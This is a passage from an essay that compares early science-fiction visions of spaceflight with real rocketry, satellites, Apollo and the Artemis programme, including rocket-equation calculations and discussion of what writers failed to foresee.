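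The fiction bears him out. In "Eine Erfindung", Dominik assures readers that the professor's ship does not use "rockets or the like". Project Gutenberg's *Der Luftpirat und sein lenkbares Luftschiff 40* offers an even better example. A storm throws a French submarine onto the rocks of Captain Mors's island. Mors, who owns a ship that can fly to other planets, uses a rocket to shoot a line to the ten survivors, as lifesavers did on European coasts, and his men haul them ashore in a basket.

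Meanwhile, the airship's reputation was rising. In 1894 a Prussian officer rejected Count Zeppelin's designs by writing "Jules Verne" in the margin, but by 1908 the Zeppelin was a national craze. *Das neue Universum*, a yearbook for young readers, printed a factual article on airships by Hugo Eckener, who later ran the Zeppelin company, in the same issue as a Dominik story about the giant Zeppelins of 1970. Brandau argues that such pairings made the future look like a continuation of the present, in which the spaceship would follow the airship as the airship had followed the balloon.

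His explanation works better for the look of the ships than for their engines. Greg and Astor had used anti-gravity years before any Zeppelin flew, and Griffith's story began to appear in *Pearson's Magazine* in January 1900, six months before the first one took off. Writers therefore already had the anti-gravity drive when German illustrators began to model spaceships on the Zeppelin. Brandau says artists still based their ships on it when they later began to draw rockets.

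The airship writers extrapolated more loosely than the Gun Club. Barbicane at least scaled up a muzzle speed, whereas they extended a sequence of machines because each had seemed more modern than the one before. Nothing about an airship's performance suggested that it could reach space.

### Hermann Ganswindt's ship

One man in Germany, the Berlin inventor Hermann Ganswindt, did propose a spaceship that worked by recoil. He had left university without a degree, sold freewheel bicycles, designed airships and helicopters, and charged the public to watch his demonstrations. Some people half-jokingly called him the "Edison of Schöneberg", after the district where he had his workshop. On 27 May 1891 (or in 1893, according to some historians), he told an audience in the Berlin Philharmonie that he had found the way to other worlds. In his design, dynamite cartridges would explode one after another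 in a chamber and drive the ship along.

Ganswindt gave the audience little reason to believe him. He did not explain the mathematics, and he announced no experiments, although he did so for his other inventions. He digressed into aliens and the rebuilding of human bodies on other planets after death. He also said that the reaction principle could not be used efficiently on Earth. This was sensible, since a slow rocket wastes most of its energy in the exhaust, but it left him nothing to demonstrate in his workshop.

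The idea still spread. In 1899 a family and fashion magazine reported his calculation that the ship could reach Mars in about 22 hours. The magazine noted that submarines already carried air in steel tanks, and suggested starting with express services between continents.

Two engineers then took up the question in the Viennese magazine *Die Zeit*. In 1900 Roman Gostkowski, a professor in Lemberg known for a book on railway mechanics, wrote that "Icarus is not dead" and was living near Berlin. He warned readers that it was arrogant to call something impossible because they didn't understand it, but he concluded that the ship was a fantasy because he believed reaction could not work in outer space. A month later Ludwig Loos replied that the problem was more basic, because no explosive was powerful enough to get a rocket into space.

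Gostkowski was wrong because a rocket pushes against its own gas and doesn't need anything like a locomotive's rail. The gas goes one way and the ship goes the other, just as a gun kicks back when it fires, and surrounding air only slows the ship. Verne had already understood this when he equipped his Moon shell with rockets, which the passengers light with matches. Invention & Technology quotes his explanation that the rockets supply their own oxygen.

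People ignored Ganswindt partly because of physics and partly because of his standing. Brandau stresses that an idea's plausibility depended partly on who proposed it, and Ganswindt had no network of expert friends and often insulted academics. In 1902 the authorities charged him with fraud over a helicopter demonstration and held him for two months. A court acquitted him of deliberate fraud, but newspapers refused his advertisements afterwards. A professor with the same design might have been received more politely, but would still have had to answer Loos's criticism.

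### The rocket equation

Loos's objection is about quantity, so it needs a calculation. Picture a ship of mass *m* at rest in empty space. It throws a small mass d*m* backwards at speed *u*. The two momentums must balance, so the ship gains a speed of *u* d*m*/*m*. With some of its fuel gone the ship is lighter, and the next kilogram of exhaust gives it a slightly bigger kick. Adding up all the kicks gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

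$$\Delta v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v/u}$$

Here Δ*v* is the ship's total gain in speed, *m*₀ its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without fuel. The mass ratio, *m*₀/*m*₁, depends only on the required gain in speed divided by the exhaust speed. It grows exponentially with that quotient, so a small change in exhaust speed can change the mass ratio greatly.

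| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio to reach 11 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 1 | 60,000 |
| Smokeless powder in Robert Goddard's test chambers, 1910s | 2.4 | about 100 |
| Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 3 | about 40 |
| Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 4.4 | 12 |

A gunpowder rocket would have to weigh 60,000 tonnes on the ground, more than the *Titanic*, for every tonne it brought to 11 kilometres a second. That figure ignores gravity and air resistance during the climb, and it assumes a faster exhaust than the rockets of the day produced. When the American physicist Goddard tested an ordinary ship's signal rocket, he found an exhaust speed of only about 0.3 kilometres a second.

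So Loos had good reason to doubt gunpowder. He had less reason to rule out every explosive, because smokeless powder had been on sale since the 1880s and a mass ratio of 100 is daunting but not absurd. In practice the ratio would have been much worse than 100, since the powder needs a heavy casing to hold the pressure. His answer was about right for the propellants an engineer could buy in 1900.

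No explosive, guncotton included, releases enough energy to lift even its own weight into space, but that doesn't justify the same answer, because a rocket doesn't have to lift all its fuel there. It leaves nearly all of it behind as exhaust, much of it at low altitude, so the energy of many kilograms goes into moving one.

If Gostkowski had been right, no improvement in fuel could have helped, but Loos's doubt rested on an exhaust speed that chemists could raise. James Dewar had first liquefied hydrogen in 1898, two years before Loos wrote, although nobody yet had a use for it in a rocket. Going from gunpowder to liquid hydrogen and oxygen multiplies the exhaust speed by a little over four and divides the mass ratio by about 5,000. The Saturn V that launched the first Moon landing weighed about 2,900 tonnes and sent some 45 tonnes towards the Moon, a ratio of about 65. That is worse than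 12 because real rockets have engines and tanks, lose speed to gravity as they climb, and in the Saturn's case burned kerosene in the first stage.

The same calculation shows that Ganswindt's rocket could not have reached Mars in 22 hours, as he claimed. The trip would require an average speed of about 700 kilometres a second, even with Mars at its closest, but dynamite gases could not leave a rocket at much more than 3 kilometres a second. The mass ratio would therefore have about a hundred digits, and the dynamite would outweigh the visible universe. Ganswindt had the right principle but no idea of the quantities involved. Loos had a fair idea of them but mistook them for a permanent limit.

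### An airship that could work on Venus

Airships may have a place in space travel after all. In the mid-2010s, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center studied the High Altitude Venus Operational Concept (HAVOC), a mission in which two astronauts would spend a month in an airship floating in Venus's atmosphere. The airship would be about 130 metres long, a few metres shorter than LZ 4.

The surface of Venus is at about 460 °C, under some 90 times the air pressure on Earth. Fifty kilometres up, the pressure is close to that at sea level on Earth, the temperature is about 75 °C, and gravity is nine-tenths of Earth's. The crew would need cooling, oxygen and protection from clouds of sulphuric acid, but not a pressure hull. Venus's atmosphere is nearly all carbon dioxide, which is heavier than air, so at that height a cubic metre of hydrogen would lift about 1.5 kilograms, more than at sea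 level on Earth. HAVOC's designers chose helium, which lifts almost as much. Breathable air would also lift about half a kilogram per cubic metre, so the crew's living space would help keep the airship aloft.

Rockets would carry the astronauts to Venus in about 110 days and back in about 300. The airship would arrive folded up behind a heat shield, enter the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second, open a parachute and inflate as it fell. Most of the weight hanging beneath it would be the rocket that takes the astronauts back up to orbit, because leaving Venus is nearly as hard as leaving the Earth.

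HAVOC never went beyond a study, and NASA has no plans to send people to Venus. But uncrewed balloons have already floated in the planet's atmosphere. In June 1985 the Soviet probes Vega 1 and Vega 2 each released a helium balloon there, and both balloons drifted for nearly two days at a height of about 54 kilometres.

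## The supporting technologies the stories left out

Griffith's fiction and the Captain Mors stories described crewed ships floating over Venus. The uncrewed Vega balloons that floated there in 1985 each carried about seven kilograms of instruments, batteries and radio, and some twenty radio telescopes on Earth picked up their signals from about 100 million kilometres away.

Supporting technologies are inventions that a machine needs to be useful but that are not part of its central idea. For spaceflight, they include radio, electronic sensors and computers. Writers often worked hard on the vehicle but left the technologies around it much as they were in their own day.

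### Slide rules on a starship

Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953) follows a farm boy, Max, who becomes a navigator on an interstellar ship. A reviewer for the fan club NESFA compares the ship's computers to giant pocket calculators. The computers can't give results in decimal, so the navigators carry printed books for converting to and from binary. SciFiWright's *Starman Jones* points out that the navigators also work out problems by slide rule before entering them. When an unhinged navigator destroys the ship's tables, Max gets everyone home because he has memorised them.

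Binary numbers use only ones and zeros. To convert 13 to binary, you divide by two repeatedly until you reach zero and note the remainders, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which read backwards give 1101. A machine that can help steer a ship between stars should be able to do this conversion.

DD-B (2007), in *Book Note*, calls the arrangement "remarkably stupid", because Charles Babbage had designed his nineteenth-century calculating engine to print decimal tables by itself. Babbage never finished it, but a Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, had a similar machine printing tables in the 1850s. Heinlein had a much closer example in UNIVAC, an American computer that did its arithmetic in decimal digits and appeared on national television on election night in November 1952. General ignorance is not much of an excuse either, since Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution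 of computers*, conclude that experts' failure to foresee how computers would change people's lives was limited to the years before 1950.

Clarke made a similar mistake. In *Childhood's End*, also from 1953, a twenty-first-century student who wants to identify a star from its catalogue number has to get an appointment through his university and visit a specialist library. In *Rendezvous with Rama*, published in 1973 and set in the 2130s, computer time is still scarce and expensive when astronomers want to analyse the path of an unusual object. Intel had begun selling a complete processor on a single chip two years before the novel came out.

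The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that writers hardly noticed the computer because the robot offered them more drama. Isaac Asimov, who made his name with robot stories, admitted in a lecture printed in NASA's *The Impact of Science on Society* that science fiction writers had not foreseen the computerization of spaceflight, which had "eluded them completely". He had given a character in *Foundation* a pocket calculator, but joked that he had described only its outside.

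The computer that flew to the Moon in 1969 weighed about 32 kilograms. It worked in binary, like Heinlein's, but a program in its memory turned the results into decimal digits on a small display. Much larger computers in Houston, linked to the ship by radio, did most of the navigation.

### Watching from home

Verne's travellers have no way to report what they find. In 1865, when the novel was published, a telegraph message needed a wire. James Clerk Maxwell published the equations that imply radio waves that same year, but Heinrich Hertz didn't produce such waves in a laboratory until the late 1880s. The Gun Club therefore sets up a giant telescope in the Rocky Mountains. At the end of the first book, its observers announce that the shell has gone into orbit around the Moon. In the sequel, they turn out never to have seen the shell, which is on its way back to Earth.

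Without radio, the only way to learn much from a voyage was to send someone and get them back. The club's original plan, to fire an empty shell, would therefore have been nearly useless as research, which Older calls "something of a shock in our remote-data age".

Wells had an advantage over Verne here, because Guglielmo Marconi had sent wireless messages across the English Channel in 1899. In *The First Men in the Moon*, the stranded Cavor transmits long reports, which a Dutch experimenter picks up by chance.

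Television is the best-known omission. According to a common claim, often credited to Asimov, no story about the first Moon landing foresaw that people would watch it live. Readers in the online discussion *Help me find a half-remembered Asimov quote!* (LarryC, 2013) traced the claim to the same NASA lecture. Asimov's own wording was more careful. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had combined the landing with television in the science fiction magazines.

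The claim that no story foresaw television coverage of space travel is also wrong. *And the second-best moon landing* (Nebus, 2009), an online discussion, quotes Harold Sherman's "All Aboard for the Moon", published in *Amazing Stories* in April 1947. Just before take-off, the hero promises that his television apparatus will "project back to earth the actual scenes as we are witnessing them". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists three more examples: Homer Eon Flint's "The Planeteer" (1918), Clarke's *Prelude to Space* (1951) and Raymond F. Jones's "The Moon is Death" (1953). By 1989, readers of the magazine named after Asimov were compiling lists of exceptions in its letters column.

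The Encyclopedia makes the more cautious claim that many of the stories leave out the television audience. That audience was obvious in 1969, when the American networks dropped their regular programmes for thirty hours or more to cover the Moon landing, according to Time, and ABC invited Asimov as one of its guests.

Sherman's hero also proposes putting a television station on the Moon to relay programmes around the Earth. The relay would work only while the Moon was above the horizon for both sender and viewer. Clarke had already published a better way to relay broadcasts.

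### Clarke's crewed relay stations

Television uses short radio waves, which travel in nearly straight lines. Longer waves can follow the curve of the Earth by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, but television's waves can't, so in 1945 a transmitter served an area only about a hundred miles across. A national network needed a repeater every fifty miles or less, and no chain of repeaters could cross an ocean.

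Clarke's article "Extra-Terrestrial Relays", in the October 1945 issue of Wireless World, proposed putting the repeaters in space. A satellite close to the Earth circles it in about 90 minutes, and a more distant one takes longer. At some distance an orbit must take exactly a day, and a satellite that moves eastward above the equator at that distance stays over the same spot on the ground.

To find that distance, set the pull of gravity at a distance *r* from the Earth's centre, *gR*²/*r*², equal to the acceleration that keeps a body moving in a circle once every *T* seconds, 4π²*r*/*T*². This gives

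$$r = \sqrt[3]{\frac{gR^2T^2}{4\pi^2}} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ kilometres}$$

or about 36,000 kilometres above the ground. Three stations spaced around this orbit would cover nearly the whole world. Clarke calculated that each could broadcast to its entire side of the globe with about 1.2 kilowatts, less than half of what London's television service used to reach an area under fifty miles in radius. Sunlight would supply the power, apart from short daily eclipses around the equinoxes, the longest lasting 69 minutes.

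The Austro-Hungarian engineer Herman Potočnik described a station in geostationary orbit in 1928, and NASA credits Clarke with building on earlier ideas to show how well the orbit would suit telecommunications. Clarke wasn't certain that the signals would get through, because in 1945 nobody had direct evidence that radio waves could pass between the ground and outer space. He suggested looking for echoes from the Moon, and the US Army detected some in January 1946.

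Clarke was right about the orbit and its use, but his stations have living quarters, laboratories and a crew, with a regular rocket service to bring supplies and replacements. According to Launius's *An historical overview of robots versus humans in spaceflight* (2008), the stations needed a crew because someone had to change the vacuum tubes, the glass devices that amplified signals in every radio of the time and burned out like light bulbs. If a station had a thousand tubes that lasted 5,000 hours each on average, one would fail every five hours. George O. Smith's wartime "Venus Equilateral" stories also featured a crewed relay station in space, and Clarke thought they might have influenced him subconsciously (Centauri Dreams, *Clarke*, 2013).

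Clarke did expect uncrewed spacecraft. In a letter that February, printed in Wireless World as *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), he predicted that a rocket would put about 100 pounds of instruments into orbit, probably within five or ten years, and broadcast their readings by radio. He put the relay stations "perhaps half a century ahead". So he could imagine a simple transmitter operating without a crew, but not a telephone exchange doing so.

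Bell Laboratories made the first transistor in December 1947. It did the same job as a tube, but it was smaller, used far less power and had no hot wire to burn out. Telstar, a relay satellite of 1962, had more than a thousand transistors and one vacuum tube. (Well-made tubes could also last for years without attention. A transatlantic telephone cable laid in 1956 had them in its repeaters on the sea floor, and it stayed in service until 1978.)

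NASA launched Syncom 2 in 1963 and Syncom 3, the first satellite to stay fixed over one point, in 1964. That was 19 years after Clarke's letter, rather than the fifty he had expected, and CBS News' *The day Arthur C. Clarke helped invent the future* attributes the error to his not foreseeing the transistor. Syncom 2 weighed about 39 kilograms in orbit. One crew member on Clarke's station would have consumed that weight of food, water and oxygen in about eight days. By July 1969, uncrewed relay satellites were in place over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, much as Clarke had drawn them, and they helped carry the pictures of the Moon landing around the world.

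### Instruments first, people later or never

Fictional explorers usually learn what a world is like by stepping onto it. In *Around the Moon*, Verne's travellers pass over the far side in darkness and see it only for a few seconds, by the light of an exploding meteor. The Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed most of the far side in October 1959, developed the film on board, scanned the pictures and sent them home by radio. In 1963 astronomers were still debating whether a spacecraft would sink into deep dust on the Moon. Luna 9 settled the question in 1966 by landing and transmitting pictures from the surface. Mariner 4 photographed Mars in 1965. Its radio was so weak that each picture took about eight hours to arrive, but the craters in the pictures ended most hopes of finding canals.

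A probe is cheaper mainly because it doesn't need air, food or a way back. By the rocket equation, a ship with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second needs a mass ratio of *e*^0.8, or about 2.2, to reach the Moon's escape velocity. So every kilogram that returns requires landing at least 2.2 kilograms on the Moon, and the rocket on Earth has to grow in proportion. The capsule that Luna 9 set down weighed about 100 kilograms, while Armstrong and Aldrin's lander weighed 15 tonnes with its fuel.

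People did accomplish more than robots on the Moon. The Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, while three Soviet robotic craft returned about 300 grams in total. But many of the jobs that planners had reserved for people did not need an astronaut's skill. Project Syndicate's *The Dream of Space* describes several of these jobs.

| Job in space | Expected role for people | What happened |
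|---|---|---|
| Relaying radio and television | Clarke's station crews | Transistors and later chips ran for years without repair |
| Astronomy | Astronauts visit Wernher von Braun's automatic telescope to change its film | Electronic sensors replaced film |
| Watching foreign armies | Soldiers live aboard the satellite | Satellites dropped film capsules, then sent images by radio |
| Exploring the outer planets | A crew and a computer, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Probes flew past Jupiter from 1973 and Saturn from 1979 |

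The US Air Force spent heavily to test the military case for putting crews in orbit. Its Manned Orbiting Laboratory, approved in 1965, was to keep two men at a time in orbit for 30 days, photographing America's adversaries. The Air Force chose 17 pilots and built prototype hardware. The government cancelled the programme in June 1969, six weeks before the Moon landing. NASA attributes the cancellation to budget pressure and competition from uncrewed satellites. Day writes in *The hour of the wolf* that these satellites were so good by then that it was hard to argue a crew could add anything. An earlier study, described in The Space Review, had concluded that an uncrewed version of the laboratory would never match the crewed one's success rate.

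Clarke still held a similar view in 1963. *The perils of spaceflight prediction*, in The Space Review, recounts a BBC interview in which he complained that satellites worth millions of pounds were failing for want of "a man with a screwdriver". Astronauts did later repair the Hubble Space Telescope, but for most satellites it has been cheaper to build in spare parts or launch a replacement than to send someone to make repairs.

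Launius and McCurdy (2007), in *Robots and humans in space flight*, say that every spaceflight visionary failed to foresee how fast robotics and electronics would advance. Crewed relay stations, observatories and spy stations would have needed regular rocket flights to bring food and relief crews. Von Braun expected 364 shuttle flights in less than a year just to prepare for the first lunar voyage, and NASA officials in 1972 expected a launch every week or two. The real shuttle averaged about four flights a year. Advances in electronics only partly explain the shortfall, because the shuttle was also costlier and harder to operate than they had hoped. But even a cheap shuttle would have had far fewer people to carry than Clarke and von Braun imagined.

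### Why writers leave things out

A novelist who followed rocketry closely in 1940 would have learned nothing about transistors, which came out of a telephone company's research into crystals. Television grew out of broadcasting, and the electronic computer largely out of wartime work on gunnery and codes. If a well-informed writer had an even chance of being right about each of six such technologies, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right would be one in 64.

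Writers also have to explain each invention to the reader, and a story that changes everything at once leaves the reader with nothing familiar. It therefore makes sense for a novelist to change the ship and leave the office, the library and the radio as they are, although this produces poor forecasts.

Some omissions also serve the plot. In a draft essay, *SCIENCE FICTION AS PREDICTION* (1975), the computer scientist John McCarthy says that authors get the world wrong because they copy one another or because a good story requires it. Max's memory can save people only because Heinlein's computers don't print decimal numbers, and the first novel can end with the fate of Verne's travellers in doubt only because they can't telegraph home. Heinlein's tables are therefore weaker evidence about his foresight than they look. The same caveat doesn't apply to Clarke, who had no plot to protect in *Wireless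 World*.

Some writers did imagine several things changing together. Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) has networked computers in ordinary homes that answer almost any question. In Frederik Pohl's *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, which began as a serial in 1965, everyone has a "joymaker", a portable link to a central computer that serves as telephone, credit card, reference library and secretary. These stories show that the omissions were not inevitable, though neither is about how people would first reach the Moon.

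The stories that did combine television with a Moon landing still missed other things. Sherman's travellers go in a rich playboy's atomic-powered ship and rely on a radio that nobody has tried before. Clarke wrote *Prelude to Space* in the late 1940s and set the landing in 1978. In an interview quoted in LarryC's discussion, he later said he had thought it ridiculous to set the landing only thirty years ahead.

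## Who would pay, who would go and why: the society in the stories

Barbicane pays for his Moon cannon by public subscription. Americans give $4 million within three days of his appeal, and foreigners add nearly $1.5 million. Verne lists the gifts humorously, country by country. Spain can spare only 110 reals because it has railways to finish, and England sends nothing. Older compares the scheme to crowdfunding in which the contributors get nothing in return, and notes that the government hardly appears.

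In 1865, it was reasonable to guess that private money would pay for spaceflight. The Cambridge Observatory that advises the club is Harvard's, and Harvard had bought its great telescope in the 1840s largely with donations from Bostonians excited about a bright comet. Verne imagined the same kind of funding on a larger scale, just as he imagined a larger gun.

Donations are hard to scale up, though. Four million dollars came to about 11 cents for each American in 1865. The Apollo programme, which landed twelve men on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, cost about $125 for each American. Had Apollo relied on donations, people who gave nothing could still have watched the landings on television and felt proud of them, so most would have had good reason to let others pay. A government avoids this problem by taxing everybody.

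### The Gun Club and Apollo

| | Gun Club | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Gifts from the public, about a quarter of them foreign | United States government |
| Cost | $5.4 million, or about $13 million at 1969 prices | $25.4 billion, as NASA told Congress in 1973 |
| Share of federal spending | None | 4.4 per cent for all of NASA in 1966, the peak year |
| Workforce | 1,500 labourers to start the digging | About 400,000 people at the peak |
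| Time from announcement to launch | 14 months | 8 years |
| Full-scale tests | None | Two uncrewed flights of the Moon rocket, then four crewed flights |
| Return journey | No plan | Part of the goal from the start |
| Motive | To do what no one had done, and to occupy idle gunners | To beat the Soviet Union |

Adjusted for inflation, Apollo cost nearly 2,000 times as much as Verne's cannon, but this overstates the gap because the country had become far richer. As a share of a year's national output, Apollo cost some 40 or 50 times as much. A good part of the extra money went towards bringing the crew home, whereas Ardan, the Frenchman in Verne's story, doesn't intend to return.

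Older observes that Barbicane proposes almost every decision of the club's committee in finished form while the other members eat sandwiches, which she sees as the myth of the lone genius. Apollo's most important design choice, by contrast, followed more than a year of disagreement among NASA's engineers about whether to land the whole spacecraft on the Moon or leave part of it in lunar orbit and send down a small lander. John Houbolt, an engineer with no authority over the project, went over his superiors' heads in 1961 to argue for the small lander. "Do we want to go to the Moon or not?" he wrote. Wernher von Braun, the programme's best-known rocket designer, had favoured another method but supported the small lander in June 1962.

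Older also points to the lack of test flights. The club fires a cat and a squirrel from a mortar, and it shuts a member inside the shell for a week to check the air supply. But it never test-fires the great cannon before launching the men. NASA tested its equipment far more thoroughly and still lost three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out in their capsule during a rehearsal on the ground.

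Verne did better on motive. Older complains that nobody in the novel gives a reason for going except to be first. Ardan invokes a "law of progress" that leads from the cart to the railway carriage to the projectile. But being first was also the main reason for Apollo. In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President John F. Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The following year he told NASA's administrator, in a meeting he recorded, "I'm not that interested in space." Older finds it striking that a Frenchman in the 1860s imagined a Moon voyage driven by the wish to plant an American flag.

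Verne left out a rival. In his opening chapters, one of the idle gunners suggests conquering England, but this is satire, not a forecast. Barbicane's promise to add the Moon to the thirty-six states of the Union is probably satire too. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 that no nation could claim the Moon. When Congress required Apollo astronauts to plant the flag, it specified that this was not a claim of sovereignty.

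Verne also assumed that the whole country would be enthusiastic. According to the historian Roger Launius, only one poll in the 1960s, at the time of the first landing, found that a majority of Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost.

### Earls, pirates and chaperones

Griffith treats the spaceship as a gentleman's yacht, which was the natural comparison in 1901, when rich men did pay for their own expeditions. His *Astronef* belongs to the Earl of Redgrave. An American professor worked out the theory of its anti-gravity force, but building the ship took the earl's fortune. When the earl collects the professor's daughter, Zaidie, from the Atlantic liner, he takes her chaperone as well, because the couple are not yet married. An old family retainer looks after the engines. On Mars they fight a fleet of airships and meet Martians who speak English.

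Captain Mors is an outlaw, but his home in space, with its bearskin and globe, resembles a prosperous European's study, and he commands a largely Indian crew. In Dominik's *Die Reise zum Mars*, nations compete for trade with the Martians, much as Germany and Britain were then competing for markets and colonies on Earth. Brandau attributes part of the appeal of such fiction to the idea of new frontiers that no one could yet map. The writers modeled life on those frontiers on the empires they knew. By 1969 Germany had lost its colonies and Britain had lost nearly all of its own, and the two countries racing to the Moon both claimed to oppose empire.

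Women mostly stay at home or travel as somebody's wife or daughter. Verne's shell carries three men, the rocket in Heinlein's *Rocket Ship Galileo* carries a man and three boys, and *Destination Moon* has a crew of four men. The only woman in *Forbidden Planet* is a scientist's daughter who grew up on the planet and becomes the captain's sweetheart. Lang's *Woman in the Moon* is an exception, since its heroine, Friede, is an astronomy student who insists on making the flight.

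The all-male crews in the stories were an accurate forecast of Apollo. All 24 people who flew to the Moon between 1968 and 1972 were white American men. NASA had chosen its first astronauts from military test pilots, and women were barred from that job. At a congressional hearing in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn said that women's absence from the field was "a fact of our social order". The Soviet Union sent Valentina Tereshkova into orbit the next year, but no American woman went to space until Sally Ride in 1983.

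So a writer who copied the customs of 1950 correctly predicted the crew of 1969 but not that of 2026. In April 2026 Christina Koch became the first woman to fly around the Moon, on a crew that included Victor Glover, who is Black, and Jeremy Hansen, a Canadian. Customs may change slowly enough for copying them to be a good way to forecast twenty years ahead, though a poor way to forecast seventy-five. The stories also overlooked the work women would do on the ground. Margaret Hamilton, for example, led the team that wrote Apollo's flight software.

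### Businessmen on the Moon

By the twentieth century, fictional Moon flights usually had investors. In *Woman in the Moon*, financiers who control the world's gold supply take over the expedition because a professor believes the Moon has gold.

In *Destination Moon* (1950), the aircraft manufacturer Jim Barnes asks other industrialists to pay for an atomic-powered rocket. He tells them that the government can't mobilise the necessary talent in peacetime without fatal delay, and that only American industry can do the job. A general adds that whoever first launches missiles from the Moon will control the Earth. One industrialist objects that the government paid for such work during the war, and is told that it will pay for this too if they succeed.

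The film's businessmen are therefore less independent than they look, because they expect a military customer. They were right that industry would do most of the building, since private contractors such as Boeing and Grumman made Apollo's rockets and landers. But Barnes was wrong about the government's limits, because eleven years later, in peacetime, the government began to mobilise the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo.

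Heinlein, who helped write the film, gave a fuller account of private finance in "The Man Who Sold the Moon", a long story from the same year. His hero, the tycoon D. D. Harriman, has wanted to go to the Moon since boyhood and raises the money by whatever means he can. Under an old legal rule, a landowner's property extends upwards without limit. The Moon passes directly overhead only in a belt around the equator, so Harriman acquires claims from countries there. He persuades a soft-drink company to pay him to keep a rival's trademark off the Moon's face. He also sells stamp collectors envelopes that will supposedly travel on the rocket, and encourages a rumour about diamonds.

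Heinlein's chart of his imagined future puts the first flight in 1978. He understood that the flight would earn little by itself, so Harriman sells publicity, souvenirs and hope. Apollo 15's crew carried hundreds of unauthorised stamped envelopes to the Moon in 1971, some of them for a German dealer, and NASA reprimanded the astronauts. Yet Heinlein makes the whole project depend on one obsessed millionaire, much as Verne's depends on Barbicane. Harriman's partners think it is a terrible investment, and they won't let him fly because the company depends on him.

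### What becomes possible and what people choose

These plots mix two kinds of claim. A capability forecast is a claim that something will become possible, such as "by 1980 a rocket will be able to carry people to the Moon". A forecast of choice is a claim that people will actually do it. Physics and engineering bear on the first. The second also depends on who would pay, what they would get for the money, and what else they could buy with it. For any one project, the two combine like this:

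$$P(\text{done}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{chosen, if possible})$$

Suppose someone in 1950 saw a 90 per cent chance that a Moon base would be possible by 2000, and a one-in-three chance that anyone would pay for it if it were. The chance of a base by 2000 would then be 30 per cent. A writer who ignored funding would put it at 90 per cent, three times too high, even with perfect engineering judgement. In 1949, in a set of predictions whose scoring is still disputed, Heinlein came close to separating what was possible from what would be funded when he wrote that interplanetary travel was "yours when you pay for it".

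A landing and a settlement also need different kinds of choice. A single landing needs one burst of support, whereas a settlement needs someone to renew the funding year after year. If a programme has a 90 per cent chance of getting its money each year, its chance of lasting twenty years is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about one in eight. Apollo needed eight years of funding to reach the Moon, and its budget had begun to shrink well before it got there.

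### Why the landings stopped in 1972

Very few writers expected people to reach the Moon and then stop going. The science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle used to say that he had always known he would see the first man on the Moon but never dreamed he would see the last. Scientists made the same mistake, and experts whom the RAND Corporation surveyed in the 1960s expected a permanent lunar base by the early 1980s. J. G. Ballard was an exception. His story "The Cage of Sand", published in 1962, seven years before Apollo 11, is set among the derelict launch pads and hotels of Cape Canaveral.

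NASA's share of federal spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by almost half by the time Armstrong landed. In 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned landings. President Richard Nixon appointed a panel that proposed a space station, a lunar base and a flight to Mars in the 1980s, but in 1972 he approved only the shuttle. Apollo 17 left the Moon that December, and nobody went back for more than fifty-three years.

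One explanation is that the writers were right about the technology, but politicians declined to pay for it. This fits the decisions of 1970 well. NASA had trained crews, a method that had worked, and leftover rockets, some of which are now in museums. The United States had also won the race to the Moon, which removed Kennedy's reason for paying. The Soviet Union gave up on its Moon rocket in the mid-1970s, after all four test launches failed.

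The other explanation is that going to the Moon was never worth what the stories assumed. In Lang's film, the reason for the voyage is gold. If the 382 kilograms of rock and soil from the Apollo landings had been pure gold, they would have sold for about $700,000 at 1972 prices, while the programme cost $25.4 billion. The general's missile base in *Destination Moon* is no better a reason to go, because a missile takes days to arrive from the Moon and about half an hour from the other side of the Earth. Uncrewed probes could do much of the science. National prestige was worth a great deal, but most of it came with the first landing.

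The long gap favours the second explanation. If Nixon's government had merely been short-sighted, some later government or company should have decided that landing people on the Moon was worth the money. George H. W. Bush announced a return to the Moon in 1989, and George W. Bush announced another in 2004. Congress wouldn't fund the first plan, whose estimated cost ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Barack Obama cancelled the second in 2010. No other government or any company landed anyone there.

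These later refusals are not quite independent evidence, however, because the decision to stop made it more expensive to resume. Once the factories had stopped making Saturn V rockets and the engineers had found other work, the ability to reach the Moon decayed. In 1970 a president could have bought another landing for the cost of flying existing hardware, but by 1989 he would have had to pay for most of a new Apollo program. A forecaster who assumes that technology only accumulates will miss this effect.

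### The Moon in late 2026

Crewed lunar flight has only just resumed. Artemis II carried Koch and her three crewmates around the Moon in April 2026 without landing or entering lunar orbit. Under a revised plan (NASA, 2026), the next mission, Artemis III, will be a docking test in Earth orbit in mid-2027. The first landing, Artemis IV, is to follow in early 2028, with another late that year and then about one a year. In October, Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported that NASA considered the docking test on schedule.

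Two private companies, SpaceX and Blue Origin, are building landers for NASA, which will choose between them once tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). SpaceX's Starship uses most of its propellant to reach Earth orbit, so tankers must refill it before it can go on to the Moon. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, reports that nobody yet knows how many flights this will take. The astronauts also need new spacesuits, and *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) lists both the suits and the landers as factors that will set the date.

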